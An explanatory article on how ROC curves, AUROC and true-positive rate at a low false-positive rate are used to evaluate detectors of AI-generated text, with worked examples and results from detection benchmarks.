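# AUROC and True-Positive Rate at a Low False-Positive Rate in the Evaluation of AI Detectors

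## What do ROC curves, AUROC and true-positive rates measure?

A detector of machine-generated text estimates whether a language model or a person wrote a document. Researchers usually rank detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. AUROC is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how well a detector separates machine text from human text across all possible thresholds for flagging a document. The true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate describes performance at a single threshold. It is the share of machine text the detector catches while wrongly flagging only, say, 1% of human texts. A benchmark's ranking of detectors can depend on which of the two measures it reports.

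Radar and electrical engineers began developing ROC analysis in 1941, during the Second World War, to detect enemy objects on the battlefield. Psychologists soon applied it to human perception. Later, medical researchers used it to judge diagnostic tests, and machine learning researchers used it to compare classifiers.

### From a text to a flag

Most detectors first compute a score, a single number for the whole document, and then compare it with a threshold chosen beforehand. In what follows, a higher score always means that the document is more likely to be machine text, so the detector flags a document as machine text if its score is at or above the threshold. Choosing the threshold is separate from designing the detector. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) leaves the threshold to the user, who must balance false alarms against missed machine text.

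Detectors differ mainly in how they compute the score. A zero-shot detector uses the probabilities of an existing language model and needs no labelled examples. A trained detector is a classifier fitted to labelled human and machine texts, often by further training a small language model. Trained detectors do well on the kind of text they learned from, but Bao and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which they did worse on unfamiliar subjects or on the output of unfamiliar models. Commercial detectors such as GPTZero may use both techniques.

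### How Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT score a text

Two zero-shot detectors that are common in this literature both use the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). *Glimpse* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to Fast-DetectGPT, gives an example in which, after the word "President", a model assigns 0.37 to "Joe", 0.24 to "Biden" and 0.11 to "Donald". Running a model over a finished document therefore gives a probability for each token in the text.

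Language models tend to write with tokens of high probability, and people do so less. The usual summary of this is the log-perplexity of a text, which is low when the text is predictable:

log-perplexity = −(1/L) × the sum of log p(token | the tokens before it), for a text of L tokens

The simplest zero-shot detector would flag every text with a low perplexity, but it fails when the prompt was unusual. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild et al., 2024) calls this the capybara problem, after a request to GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The detector receives only the answer, and without the prompt, a capybara among black holes is very improbable. Falcon, the open model used for scoring, gave the passage a perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text, so a detector that used perplexity alone would classify it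 as human.

Binoculars, their detector, divides by a baseline to correct for this. Besides the log-perplexity of the text it computes a cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable one model's predictions for the next token are, on average, under a second and closely related model:

B = log-perplexity ÷ log-cross-perplexity

A strange subject raises both quantities, so its effect largely cancels out in the ratio. The ratio is low when the author's choices were about as predictable as a language model's would have been on the same subject, and higher when they were less predictable. The capybara passage has a ratio of 0.73, which is below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classifies it as machine text. Binoculars uses Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version here, and neither model wrote the passage.

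The raw Binoculars ratio, B, runs opposite to the convention that a higher score indicates machine-generated text. *NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) therefore replaces B with 1 − B. The capybara passage then scores 0.27 against a threshold of 0.099, and every document keeps the same classification.

Fast-DetectGPT compares the words in the text with the words that could have stood there instead. It keeps the original passage fixed and draws, by default, 10,000 alternatives for each token from a model's predictions at that position. Every one of the resulting 10,000 sequences has a log-probability of its own, and these have a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The score is

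d = (log-probability of the actual text − μ) ÷ σ

or the number of standard deviations by which the actual text is more probable than its typical alternative. Subtracting μ does a job similar to the division in Binoculars, since it makes allowance for passages in which any continuation would have been improbable. Bao and colleagues found that human texts lie close to 0 on this scale and machine texts around 3.

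Those are typical values, but some people write predictably and some machine text is unusual. The two groups of scores therefore overlap, so no threshold can classify every text correctly.

### The two rates

Suppose that a detector has scored ten documents, five from each group (the scores are invented):

- human texts: 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.90
- machine texts: 0.30, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.95

At a threshold of 0.50, the detector flags four machine texts and the human text that scored 0.90. The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of machine texts that the detector flags, here 4/5 or 80%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags, here 1/5 or 20%.

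The TPR is the share of machine texts that a detector flags, and the FPR is the share of human texts that it flags. Adding a thousand more human texts of the same kind would therefore leave both rates about the same, but it would make any given flag much less likely to be correct.

### Building the curve

Moving the threshold changes both rates. With a threshold above 0.95, the detector flags nothing. As the threshold drops, the detector flags the documents one by one, starting with the highest score.

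| Threshold | Document that crosses it | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.95 | none | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| 0.95 | machine | 0/5 | 1/5 |
| 0.90 | human | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 0.80 | machine | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| 0.70 | machine | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| 0.60 | machine | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| 0.40 | human | 2/5 | 4/5 |
| 0.35 | human | 3/5 | 4/5 |
| 0.30 | machine | 3/5 | 5/5 |
| 0.20 | human | 4/5 | 5/5 |
| 0.10 | human | 5/5 | 5/5 |

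The ROC curve plots these pairs, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical. Flach (2007), in *UAI’07 tutorial on ROC analysis*, gives a quick way to draw it by hand. The curve starts at the bottom left corner and takes one step per document, from the highest score to the lowest. Each machine text moves it up by one divided by the number of machine texts, and each human text moves it right by one divided by the number of human texts. If a human and a machine text have the same score, the line runs diagonally. Ten documents with ten different scores give eleven distinct settings, because all thresholds between two neighbouring scores produce the same pair.

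In the example, the line goes up one step, right one, up three, right two, up one, and right two to the top right corner. A good detector's curve climbs steeply at the left edge because the detector flags most machine texts before the threshold is low enough to flag many human ones.

Anyone who uses the detector must choose one point on this curve, the operating point. If no false positive is acceptable, a single high-scoring human text forces the threshold above 0.90, and the detector catches one machine text in five. If the user accepts flagging one human text in five, the threshold can drop to 0.60, and the detector catches four machine texts in five.

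Such a point is usually given as the TPR at a chosen FPR. The example has a TPR of 20% at 0% FPR and 80% at 20% FPR. It has no point at 5% FPR, because with five human texts the FPR moves in steps of 20 points. Real evaluations use more documents, which makes it possible to measure the TPR at FPRs well below 20%. Bao and colleagues report that Fast-DetectGPT caught 87% of ChatGPT's stories at 1% FPR and 98% at 10% FPR. Both figures come from the same detector and the same scores, with different thresholds.

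### The area under the curve

AUROC summarizes the whole ROC curve as one number, the area under it. In the example, the curve is a staircase with five columns, each 0.2 wide, whose heights from left to right are 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0. The area is 0.2 × (0.2 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 1.0 + 1.0) = 0.76. AUROC is also the average TPR over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1, including rates at which nobody would run a detector.

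The same number has another reading, which looks at first as if it had nothing to do with areas. Take one machine text and one human text at random: AUROC is the probability that the machine text has the higher score. With five texts on each side there are 25 possible pairs, and it is quick to count them:

- the machine text at 0.30 beats two human texts (0.10 and 0.20)
- those at 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 beat four each, all except the one at 0.90
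- the one at 0.95 beats all five

That makes 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 5 = 19 correctly ordered pairs out of 25, or 0.76 again.

This agreement holds beyond this example. Each column of the staircase represents one human text, and its height is the share of machine texts that score above that text. The leftmost column represents the human text at 0.90, and only one machine text in five scores higher. Adding up the columns therefore counts the pairs, one human text at a time.

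Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists. They credited the underlying results to earlier work by Green and Swets on signal detection and by Bamber on the link to the Wilcoxon test, which tests whether one group tends to have higher values than another. They scored each pair of one normal and one abnormal case as 1 if the pair was correctly ordered, ½ if it was tied and 0 if it was wrongly ordered. Their example used brain scans that a single reader had rated on a five-step scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. The 58 normal and 51 abnormal cases form 2,958 pairs, and the scores added up to 2,642. Dividing the total score by the number of pairs gives 0.893, which matches the area they measured under the curve that joins the reader's points with straight lines.

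The count uses only the order of the scores. If the top machine text in the example had scored 0.91 or 500 instead of 0.95, it would still rank above the same five human texts, and the AUROC would still be 0.76. One table can therefore compare Binoculars, whose ratios lie a little below or above 1, with Fast-DetectGPT, whose scores run from about 0 to 3 and beyond. For the same reason, AUROC doesn't show where to put the threshold. Picking out the machine-written document from a pair known to contain one is also easier than the task most users have, which is to judge a single document on its own.

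### What the values mean

An AUROC of 1.0 means that every machine text scores higher than every human text, so some threshold catches all the machine texts with no false positives. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the scores are no better than random numbers. A detector that flagged documents at random, whatever the rate, would flag the same share of both groups. Its ROC curve would follow the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, which has half of the square's area beneath it.

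An AUROC below 0.5 means that human texts tend to score higher than machine texts. Sometimes reversing the sign of the score is enough to fix this. In *Glimpse*, Bao and colleagues test several simple scores, including entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. With GPT-3.5 as the scoring model, entropy had an AUROC of 0.0381 on stories by Claude 3 Opus, because the machine stories almost always had lower entropy than the human ones. Reversing the sign would give an AUROC of 0.9619.

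Reversing a score is safe only if its direction is the same for every kind of text, and entropy's direction varied. On text by GPT-4, entropy had an AUROC of 0.2694 for stories and 0.6353 for news, so reversing it would have helped with the stories but hurt with the news. Trained detectors can also fall below 0.5. OpenAI had built a classifier on the language model RoBERTa to recognise GPT-2's output. When Bao and colleagues tested the larger version on GPT-4's text, its AUROC was 0.6879 for news but 0.3821 for stories, which means it gave the human-written story the higher score more often than not. Someone with labelled stories could spot this and reverse the score, but a user with only unlabelled documents could not tell that it was needed.

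## Why do detection benchmarks report AUROC?

Most papers on text detection propose a new way of scoring a document and have to show that it separates machine text from human text better than older methods do. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers can make that comparison without choosing a threshold for each detector.

### Ranking without a threshold

Unlike AUROC, accuracy, the share of all documents that a detector classifies correctly, requires a threshold. *Fight Poison with Poison* (Duan, Zhou and Li, 2026) reports accuracy for three zero-shot detectors, Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and LRR. For this, the researchers used between 32 and 256 labelled texts to fit a logistic regression that turned each raw score into a probability of machine text, and they set the threshold at 0.5. The resulting accuracy depends on both the detector and the regression. On RAID, a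 large benchmark of machine text, Binoculars had an average accuracy of 84.1% with 32 labelled texts and 83.4% with 64, though its scores for the test documents were the same both times.

That difference is small, but a threshold learned on the wrong kind of text can cause much larger errors. Li and colleagues built the benchmark *MAGE* (2023) from ten collections of human writing, including news, stories and scientific abstracts, and the output of 27 language models. In one experiment, they trained detectors on nine collections and tested them on the tenth. Their best detector, a classifier built on the language model Longformer, correctly classified 98.75% of the machine texts but only 38.05% of the human ones, an FPR of about 62%. Its AUROC was still 0.93. Most human texts scored below most machine texts, so the main fault was the threshold.

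GLTR, an older detector, seemed to have the same problem in that test. It caught 97.12% of machine texts but recognised 15.84% of human texts as human. But its AUROC was only 0.72, so a better threshold would probably have helped it much less. A developer who saw only the error rates could not easily tell the two cases apart.

AUROC requires a score for each text. Li and colleagues' human annotators gave only a verdict, as did ChatGPT when asked directly, so *MAGE* reports error rates for both but no AUROC.

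### Mixed and small test sets

AUROC also stays the same when the ratio of human to machine texts changes. A detector that catches 90% of machine texts and wrongly flags 30% of human texts has an accuracy of 80% on a test set with equal numbers of both. Its accuracy drops to 72% if human texts outnumber machine texts nine to one, and rises to 88% if the ratio is reversed. With the reversed ratio, a detector that flagged every document would have an accuracy of 90% but an AUROC of 0.5.

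Benchmarks differ in their ratio of human to machine texts. Duan and colleagues tested on 1,000 human texts and 1,000 machine texts. In *WAVEDETECT*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on about six million texts from RAID. Machine texts heavily outnumber human ones in RAID, so the researchers gave the human texts nine times the weight. The ratio still matters to anyone who has to act on a flag, but that ratio depends on where they use the detector.

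Benchmarks also report AUROC because their test sets are small. *Glimpse*, by Bao and colleagues, used 150 human texts and 150 matching machine texts per dataset. AUROC uses all 22,500 possible pairs of a human text and a machine text. The pairs aren't independent, since every text appears in 150 of them, but the estimate is fairly steady. By the usual approximation, an AUROC of 0.98 on such a set has a standard error of about 0.008. The TPR at 1% FPR is noisier because it depends on the scores of the one or two highest-scoring human texts.

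Tables often give more decimals than the data support. On news written by ChatGPT, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.9808 with GPT-3.5 as its scoring model and 0.9815 with GPT-4. The test set is too small for a difference of 0.0007 to be a reason to prefer either model.

### From DetectGPT to the papers of 2026

*DetectGPT* (Mitchell et al., 2023) set the pattern for later work on zero-shot detection. Its detector makes many slightly altered copies of a passage and measures how much less probable they are than the original under a language model. This drop tends to be larger for machine text than for human text. The paper summarised the result as a gain of over 0.1 AUROC over the strongest earlier zero-shot method, on news articles generated by several models.

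Later in 2023, *A Survey on Detection of LLMs-Generated Content* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) found that earlier studies had mostly used AUROC. It also described an existing objection that two detectors with an AUROC of 0.99 can differ greatly in quality for a user. For that reason, Krishna and colleagues and the paper that introduced the detector DNA-GPT had also reported the TPR at 1% FPR.

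That addition has spread unevenly, as the placement of the measures shows:

| Work | Main results table | Elsewhere in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| *MAGE*, 2023 | AUROC, with the shares of human and machine texts classified correctly | |
| Bao and colleagues, *Glimpse*, 2024 | AUROC | accuracy in a later table; ROC curves for low FPRs |
| Duan and colleagues, 2026 | accuracy and F1, which combines precision and recall | TPR at 1% FPR in an appendix |
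| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | AUROC and TPR at 0.1% FPR | AUROC alone for attacks, newer models and unfamiliar subjects |

Liu and colleagues report both AUROC and true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate (FPR) for ordinary RAID texts. For medical and legal documents, which their detector was not trained on, they report only AUROC, which averages 0.9560. That average doesn't show how many AI-written documents of these kinds the detector would catch at 0.1% FPR, although they recommend the detector for sensitive uses such as checking academic work.

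The choice of metric for the main table can also change which detector looks better. In Duan and colleagues' main table, Binoculars has a higher overall accuracy than Fast-DetectGPT (85.9% against 84.5%), but in their appendix, Fast-DetectGPT catches more machine texts at 1% FPR (68.1% against 50.8%).

Once a field has a customary measure, researchers have a reason to keep using it. Bao and colleagues reran DetectGPT on the news, story and medical question datasets used in earlier work. Its average AUROC was 0.7422, compared with 0.9057 for Fast-DetectGPT with an open scoring model and 0.9537 with GPT-3.5. They called the increase from 0.9057 to 0.9537 an improvement of 51%, meaning that it closed 51% of the gap between 0.9057 and a perfect 1.

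Detectors' AUROCs are comparable only if they were measured on the same texts. In *MAGE*, DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.92 on text by a model whose probabilities it could access and 0.57 on text by a mixture of models. If a new table included an AUROC copied from an old paper, the difference between that score and the others would therefore reflect the test sets as much as the detectors.

### The total-variation bound

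Researchers also use AUROC to argue about whether reliable detection is possible. The argument starts from the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. TV is the largest difference, across all sets of possible texts, between the probability that a machine text belongs to the set and the probability that a human text does. It is 0 if people and models produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

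A detector with a fixed threshold flags one such collection. Its TPR is the probability that a machine text falls inside, and its FPR is the probability that a human text does, so the two can't differ by more than TV:

TPR ≤ FPR + TV (and TPR ≤ 1)

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, derive the same inequality from Le Cam's lemma. By this lemma, the FPR and the share of machine texts that a detector misses always add up to at least 1 − TV.

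On the ROC plot this ceiling is a line that starts at height TV on the left edge, rises at 45 degrees and reaches the top where the FPR is 1 − TV. The part of the square above it is a right-angled triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. Subtracting the triangle from the square, or integrating the ceiling over all FPRs from 0 to 1, gives

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With TV = 0.5, the AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875, and the TPR at 1% FPR can be at most 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.51.

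| TV | AUROC at most | TPR at 1% FPR at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 0.91 |

Even the best possible detector may fall well short of these ceilings. Suppose that half of all human texts are of kinds that no model ever writes, and the other half are indistinguishable from machine text. TV is again 0.5. A detector can clear the first half with certainty but can only guess on the rest. To keep the FPR at 1%, it can flag only one in fifty of the texts it can't tell apart. It therefore catches 2% of machine texts, compared with the ceiling of 51%, and its AUROC is 0.75.

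A likelihood-ratio detector, which directly compares the two probabilities of a text, reaches the line at one threshold, where the two probabilities are equal. Chakraborty and colleagues write that such a detector always attains the AUROC bound, but it would have to follow the line along its whole length to do so, which happens only for special pairs of distributions.

The inequality also holds for a single detector if TV is replaced with the largest gap between TPR and FPR that the detector reaches at any threshold. A given AUROC therefore guarantees a minimum size for that gap. An AUROC of 0.93, like Longformer's on unfamiliar text, guarantees a gap of at least about 0.63 at some threshold. That threshold would classify at least 81% of texts correctly, averaging the rates for human and AI text, while Longformer's actual threshold achieved 68%. Each unfamiliar collection might need a different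 threshold, and finding one takes labelled texts.

### Does the bound make detection impossible?

Sadasivan and colleagues introduced the AUROC bound in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) and used it to argue that reliable detection is becoming harder. A detector with an AUROC above 0.9 needs a TV above about 0.55, so human and machine text must be very different. Their estimates of TV fell as language models became more advanced, and an adversary can reduce TV further by using a strong model to imitate human writing. They made an exception for watermarked models, which leave a deliberate statistical trace in their output that can keep TV high.

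The review *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) repeats the conclusion that if TV is very small, even the best detector may do only slightly better than a random one.

Chakraborty and colleagues accept the inequality and reject the conclusion. They argue that a detector often has more than one text to go on. Their example is a Twitter account that is either a bot or a person and has posted many times. If the posts are independent and all come from the same source, the detector can judge them as one large sample. The TV between a sample of n machine posts and a sample of n human posts grows with n:

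TV for n texts = 1 − exp(−n·I + o(n))

Here I is the Chernoff information, which measures how easily the two sources can be distinguished from repeated observations, and o(n) is a correction that becomes negligible relative to n. If the sources differ at all, I is positive, so the TV for the whole sample and the upper bound on AUROC both approach 1 as n grows.

The number of texts needed can be large. Chakraborty and colleagues find that, to reach an AUROC of A when a single text has a TV of δ, the best detector needs a sample of the order of

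(1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − A))

For δ = 0.1 and A = 0.9, the formula gives about 230 texts, up to an unspecified constant factor. Halving δ quadruples this number. So if models keep getting closer to human writing, as Sadasivan and colleagues found, detection of this kind stays possible but requires more and more text.

The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) agrees with Chakraborty and colleagues, arguing that the impossibility result ignores the number and length of the texts. That seems right for an account with thousands of posts, provided a person and a model don't take turns writing them. A teacher with one essay is closer to the case that worried Sadasivan and colleagues. A longer essay gives a detector more evidence, but the teacher can't collect another 229 essays known to come from the same source.

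### Choosing between scores

AUROC is most useful during development, when a researcher has several candidate scores and no particular user in mind. For example, Fast-DetectGPT needs a probability for every possible next token, but commercial models return only the top few. *Glimpse* estimates the rest by assuming that the probabilities shrink by a constant factor from one rank to the next. When Bao and colleagues set the missing probabilities to zero instead, the average AUROC fell from 0.9630 to 0.9311. They could see that the estimates helped without choosing a threshold for either version.

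AUROC helps researchers compare scoring models. On text from five language models, Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC was 0.6788 with the small open model Phi-2, 0.9191 with OpenAI's Babbage and 0.9554 with GPT-4. Phi-2's average is far enough below the other two to rule it out as a scoring model.

Bao and colleagues also plotted ROC curves to compare Babbage and GPT-4. GPT-4 caught more machine text at FPRs between 1% and 10%, except when ChatGPT had written it. Babbage did better throughout at FPRs below 0.1%, despite its lower average AUROC. However, the curves are based on 450 human texts, so an FPR below 0.1% means no false positives, and a single high-scoring human text could have changed which model did better.

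## How can a detector with a high AUROC catch so little?

AUROC averages a detector's true-positive rate over all false-positive rates, but a user needs the detector to work at only one of them, usually a few percent or less. A detector can catch little AI-written text at that rate and still have a high AUROC if its true-positive rate is high across the rest of the range.

Liu and colleagues write the average as an integral, where f is the FPR:

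AUROC = ∫₀¹ TPR(f) df

The AUROC gives equal weight to FPR ranges of equal width. The range from 0% to 5% is a twentieth of the horizontal axis, so it contributes at most 0.05 to the AUROC, even if the detector catches every machine text there. The range above 50% can contribute 0.5. Suppose one detector catches 40 percentage points less machine text than another at every FPR below 5%. This lowers its AUROC by 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02. It can make up the difference by catching 4 percentage points more at every FPR above 50%, where it would wrongly flag at least half of all human texts.

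Medical researchers have made the same complaint. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, a study of CT scans of the colon, rejects AUROC as a summary because most of the specificities (1 − FPR) it averages over never occur in clinical practice. One remedy is to average the TPR over only the low FPRs. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) does this by dividing the area under the ROC curve between 0% and 5% FPR by 0.05.

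### What an AUROC guarantees

A high enough AUROC does guarantee something at a low FPR. Call the TPR at some chosen FPR, f, by the letter T. The ROC curve never falls as the FPR rises, so everywhere to the left of f its height is at most T. A rectangle of width f and height 1 − T, in the top left corner of the plot, therefore lies entirely above the curve. The whole area above the curve is 1 − AUROC, and the rectangle can't be larger than that:

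f × (1 − T) ≤ 1 − AUROC

Rearranging gives the minimum TPR:

TPR(f) ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC)/f

When the right-hand side is zero or negative, the AUROC guarantees nothing at that FPR.

| AUROC | Guaranteed TPR at 10% FPR | at 5% FPR | at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 80% | 0% |
| 0.995 | 95% | 90% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 98% | 90% |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 must catch at least 80% of machine texts at 5% FPR, but it could catch none at 1%. With an AUROC of 0.95, it could catch none even at 5%. The lower the FPR, the higher the AUROC needed to guarantee a given TPR. Cui and colleagues want a website to run its detector at an FPR of about 0.1%, where guaranteeing that it catches even half of machine texts takes an AUROC of 0.9995.

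A detector with a high AUROC can catch nothing at a low FPR. In an invented example, two detectors score the same 1,000 human texts and 1,000 machine texts, which form a million human-machine pairs. The first detector ranks 11 human texts above every machine text, and the second ranks 11 machine texts below every human text. Neither makes any other mistakes. Each puts 11,000 pairs in the wrong order, so both have an AUROC of 0.989. An FPR of 1% allows ten false positives. Any threshold low enough for the first detector to flag a machine text would also flag all 11 of the misranked human texts, so it catches no machine texts at that FPR, while the second detector catches 989 of the 1,000.

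A human text at the very top of the ranking lowers AUROC as much as a machine text at the very bottom. At a low FPR, only the first kind of mistake greatly reduces the true-positive rate. Two detectors with an AUROC of 0.99 can therefore differ greatly for a user, as Yang and colleagues noted in their survey.

Most detectors catch much more than the minimum their AUROC guarantees. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a test of detectors on Kazakh text, includes a simple classifier that uses 23 surface statistics, such as the rate of punctuation and the spread of sentence lengths. Its AUROC of 0.979 guarantees a TPR of only about 5% at an FPR of 2.2%, but at that FPR it caught 78.8% of the machine text from the generators it had trained on. How far a detector is likely to exceed the minimum depends on the shape of its ROC curve.

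### Three detectors with an AUROC of 0.90

The usual way to study the shape of the ROC curve is to assume that human scores and machine scores each follow a normal distribution. Medical statisticians call this the binormal model. The human scores have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and the machine scores have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ(z) is the share of a normal population that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

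To flag a share f of human texts, the threshold has to be at μ₀ − σ₀Φ⁻¹(f). For f = 5%, Φ⁻¹(f) is −1.645, which puts the threshold 1.645 human spreads above the human mean. The share of machine texts above the same threshold is then

TPR = Φ(a + bΦ⁻¹(FPR)), where a = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ₁ and b = σ₀/σ₁

Here a is the distance between the two means, measured in machine spreads, and b is the spread of the human scores divided by the spread of the machine scores. *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests*, which sets out the same model for medical tests, also gives the area:

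AUROC = Φ(a/√(1 + b²))

Many combinations of a and b therefore give the same AUROC. For an AUROC of 0.90, the fraction inside the brackets must be 1.28, so a must be 1.43 if b is 0.5, 1.81 if b is 1, and 2.87 if b is 2. These three detectors have very different true-positive rates at a low FPR.

| b (human spread ÷ machine spread) | AUROC | TPR at 0.1% FPR | at 1% FPR | at 5% FPR | at 50% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
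| 0.5 | 0.90 | 46% | 61% | 73% | 92% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 10% | 30% | 57% | 97% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.05% | 4% | 34% | 99.8% |

At 1% FPR, the first detector catches about 16 times as much as the third. The third makes up the difference in area on the right of the plot, where it catches nearly everything. *On the Binormal Predictive Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* describes unequal spreads as tilting the curve towards the left-hand edge or the top edge of the plot. Only a curve that climbs along the left-hand edge is good for someone who can't tolerate false positives.

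Widely spread human scores lower the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate because the most machine-like human texts determine the threshold. To flag only 1% of human texts, the threshold has to sit above the scores of the other 99%. If human scores lie close together, this threshold is not far above the human average, and most machine texts clear it. With b = 0.5, it is a little below the average machine score. If human scores vary widely, the threshold has to be much higher. With b = 2, it is 1.8 machine spreads above the average machine score, so only the highest-scoring machine texts clear it. The top 1% of human texts have little effect on the AUROC because they take part in only 1% of the pairs, and getting every one of those pairs wrong lowers the AUROC by 0.01.

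A training method can also make this part of the ranking worse. Cui and colleagues added a trained classifier to the pair of Falcon-7B models that Binoculars uses, and found that the classifier ranked the tail of human text worse than a single zero-shot score did.

Real scores needn't be normally distributed, and the model gives odd results at its extremes. With b = 2 and an AUROC of 0.90, the detector catches a smaller share of machine texts than of human texts at any FPR below about 0.2%, which is worse than random flagging. Statisticians call such a dip of the ROC curve below the diagonal a hook. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, a paper on simulating radiologists' ratings, cites evidence that hooks disappear when the data are reliable, and it keeps b between 0.01 and 4 to avoid the most noticeable ones.

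If a curve bends only one way, with no dents, the guarantee is much stronger. The worst such curve at a low FPR is a straight line that climbs from the bottom left corner and reaches the top edge at an FPR of 2 × (1 − AUROC). For an AUROC of 0.99, the line reaches the top at 2% FPR, so the detector catches at least 50% at 1% FPR, where the general formula gives a minimum of 0%. For an AUROC of 0.90, the line reaches the top at 20% FPR, and the minimum is 5% at 1% FPR and 25% at 5% FPR. A detector that caught only these minimums would still be poor. Only measurement can show whether a text detector's curve has dents, and at least one measured curve, discussed below, does.

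### A low AUROC can also mislead

*The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Texts* (Tang, Chuang and Hu, 2023) compares two imaginary detectors whose AUROC is barely above chance. Detector A recognises 1% of machine texts with certainty and guesses on all other texts. Detector B has a 50.5% chance of being right on any text. Both have an AUROC of 0.505. Detector A ranks the machine text above the human text in every pair that contains one of the machine texts it recognises, and in half of the remaining pairs, which gives 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505.

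Both detectors therefore have an AUROC barely better than random guessing. But a user who sets A's threshold just above the highest human score still catches 1% of machine texts without flagging any human text. B has no such threshold, and a flag from B hardly changes the odds that a document is machine text. The ratio of A's true-positive rate to B's grows as the FPR falls, from about 2 at 1% FPR to about 100 at 0.01% FPR.

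Tang and colleagues call detector A exceptionally potent. That seems generous for a detector that misses 99% of machine texts when it avoids false positives. It might be worth running over millions of posts, but it would be worthless to a teacher with thirty essays. Regardless of how useful A is, they want researchers to report the TPR at a low FPR, as computer security researchers already do, because AUROC describes only the average case.

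### Seven detectors on unfamiliar text

Tufts, Zhao and Li (2024) tested seven detectors in *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* to measure how much the difference matters in practice. Three were trained classifiers: RADAR, T5Sentinel and the detector from *MAGE*, which they call Wild. Four were zero-shot: Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT, LogRank and PHD. LogRank uses how highly a language model ranked each word of the text among its predictions, and PHD estimates the text's intrinsic dimension, a geometric property.

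The seven tasks were answering questions, summarising, writing dialogue, writing code, writing abstracts, reviewing scientific papers and translating novels. Tufts and colleagues chose datasets that none of the detectors' developers had used for training or evaluation. For each task, they took 500 human texts and gave the prompts for the first 100 to four generators (GPT-4o and small models from the Llama-3, Mistral and Phi-3 families), producing 400 machine texts. They deliberately used more human texts than machine texts to make the low FPRs more accurate, but an FPR of 1% still corresponds to only five human texts per task.

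In tests of different prompts, asking a model to sound as human as possible had little effect on the scores, and when they did change, the text usually became easier to detect. Asking the model to rewrite a human text for clarity lowered the TPR at 1% FPR for the detectors that had been doing well.

Over the entire dataset, the results were as follows:

| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | at 5% FPR | at 10% FPR |
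|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.85 | 58% | 67% | 72% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.84 | 49% | 61% | 68% |
| LogRank | 0.78 | 9% | 40% | 50% |
| Wild | 0.68 | 11% | 19% | 29% |
| PHD | 0.68 | 8% | 23% | 37% |
| RADAR | 0.60 | 5% | 15% | 27% |
| T5Sentinel | 0.52 | 3% | 9% | 14% |

AUROC gets the broad order of the detectors right, but it can hide large gaps between them at a low FPR. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT lead in every column, and T5Sentinel is always last. LogRank's AUROC is only 0.06 below Fast-DetectGPT's, but at 1% FPR it catches less than a fifth as much. It even catches slightly less than Wild at that rate, though its AUROC is 0.09 higher.

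Binoculars somewhat resembles Tang and colleagues' detector A on a larger scale. It catches 58% of machine texts at 1% FPR and only 72% at 10% FPR. A detector that was certain about 58% of machine texts and guessed on the rest would have an AUROC of 0.79, not far below Binoculars' 0.85. At 1% FPR, Binoculars catches about twice as many machine texts as the equal-spread normal detector with an AUROC of 0.90. A detector with an unimpressive AUROC can therefore be quite useful on some texts.

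These figures may overstate how well the detectors work. The human texts were longer than the machine texts in every task except summarising (for code, they averaged about 4,500 tokens against 490), and Tufts and colleagues expected this to help detectors keep their FPR low. The generators also date from 2024, and text from newer ones may be harder to detect.

To show that AUROC alone is not enough, they point to a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 on one task but a TPR below 20% at 1% FPR. RADAR's result on translations by Llama-3 matches this description, with an AUROC of 0.891 and a TPR of 18%. Their appendix has starker cases. On scientific reviews, Wild had a slightly higher AUROC than Binoculars (0.944 versus 0.936), but at 1% FPR it caught 24% of the machine reviews, while Binoculars caught 75%.

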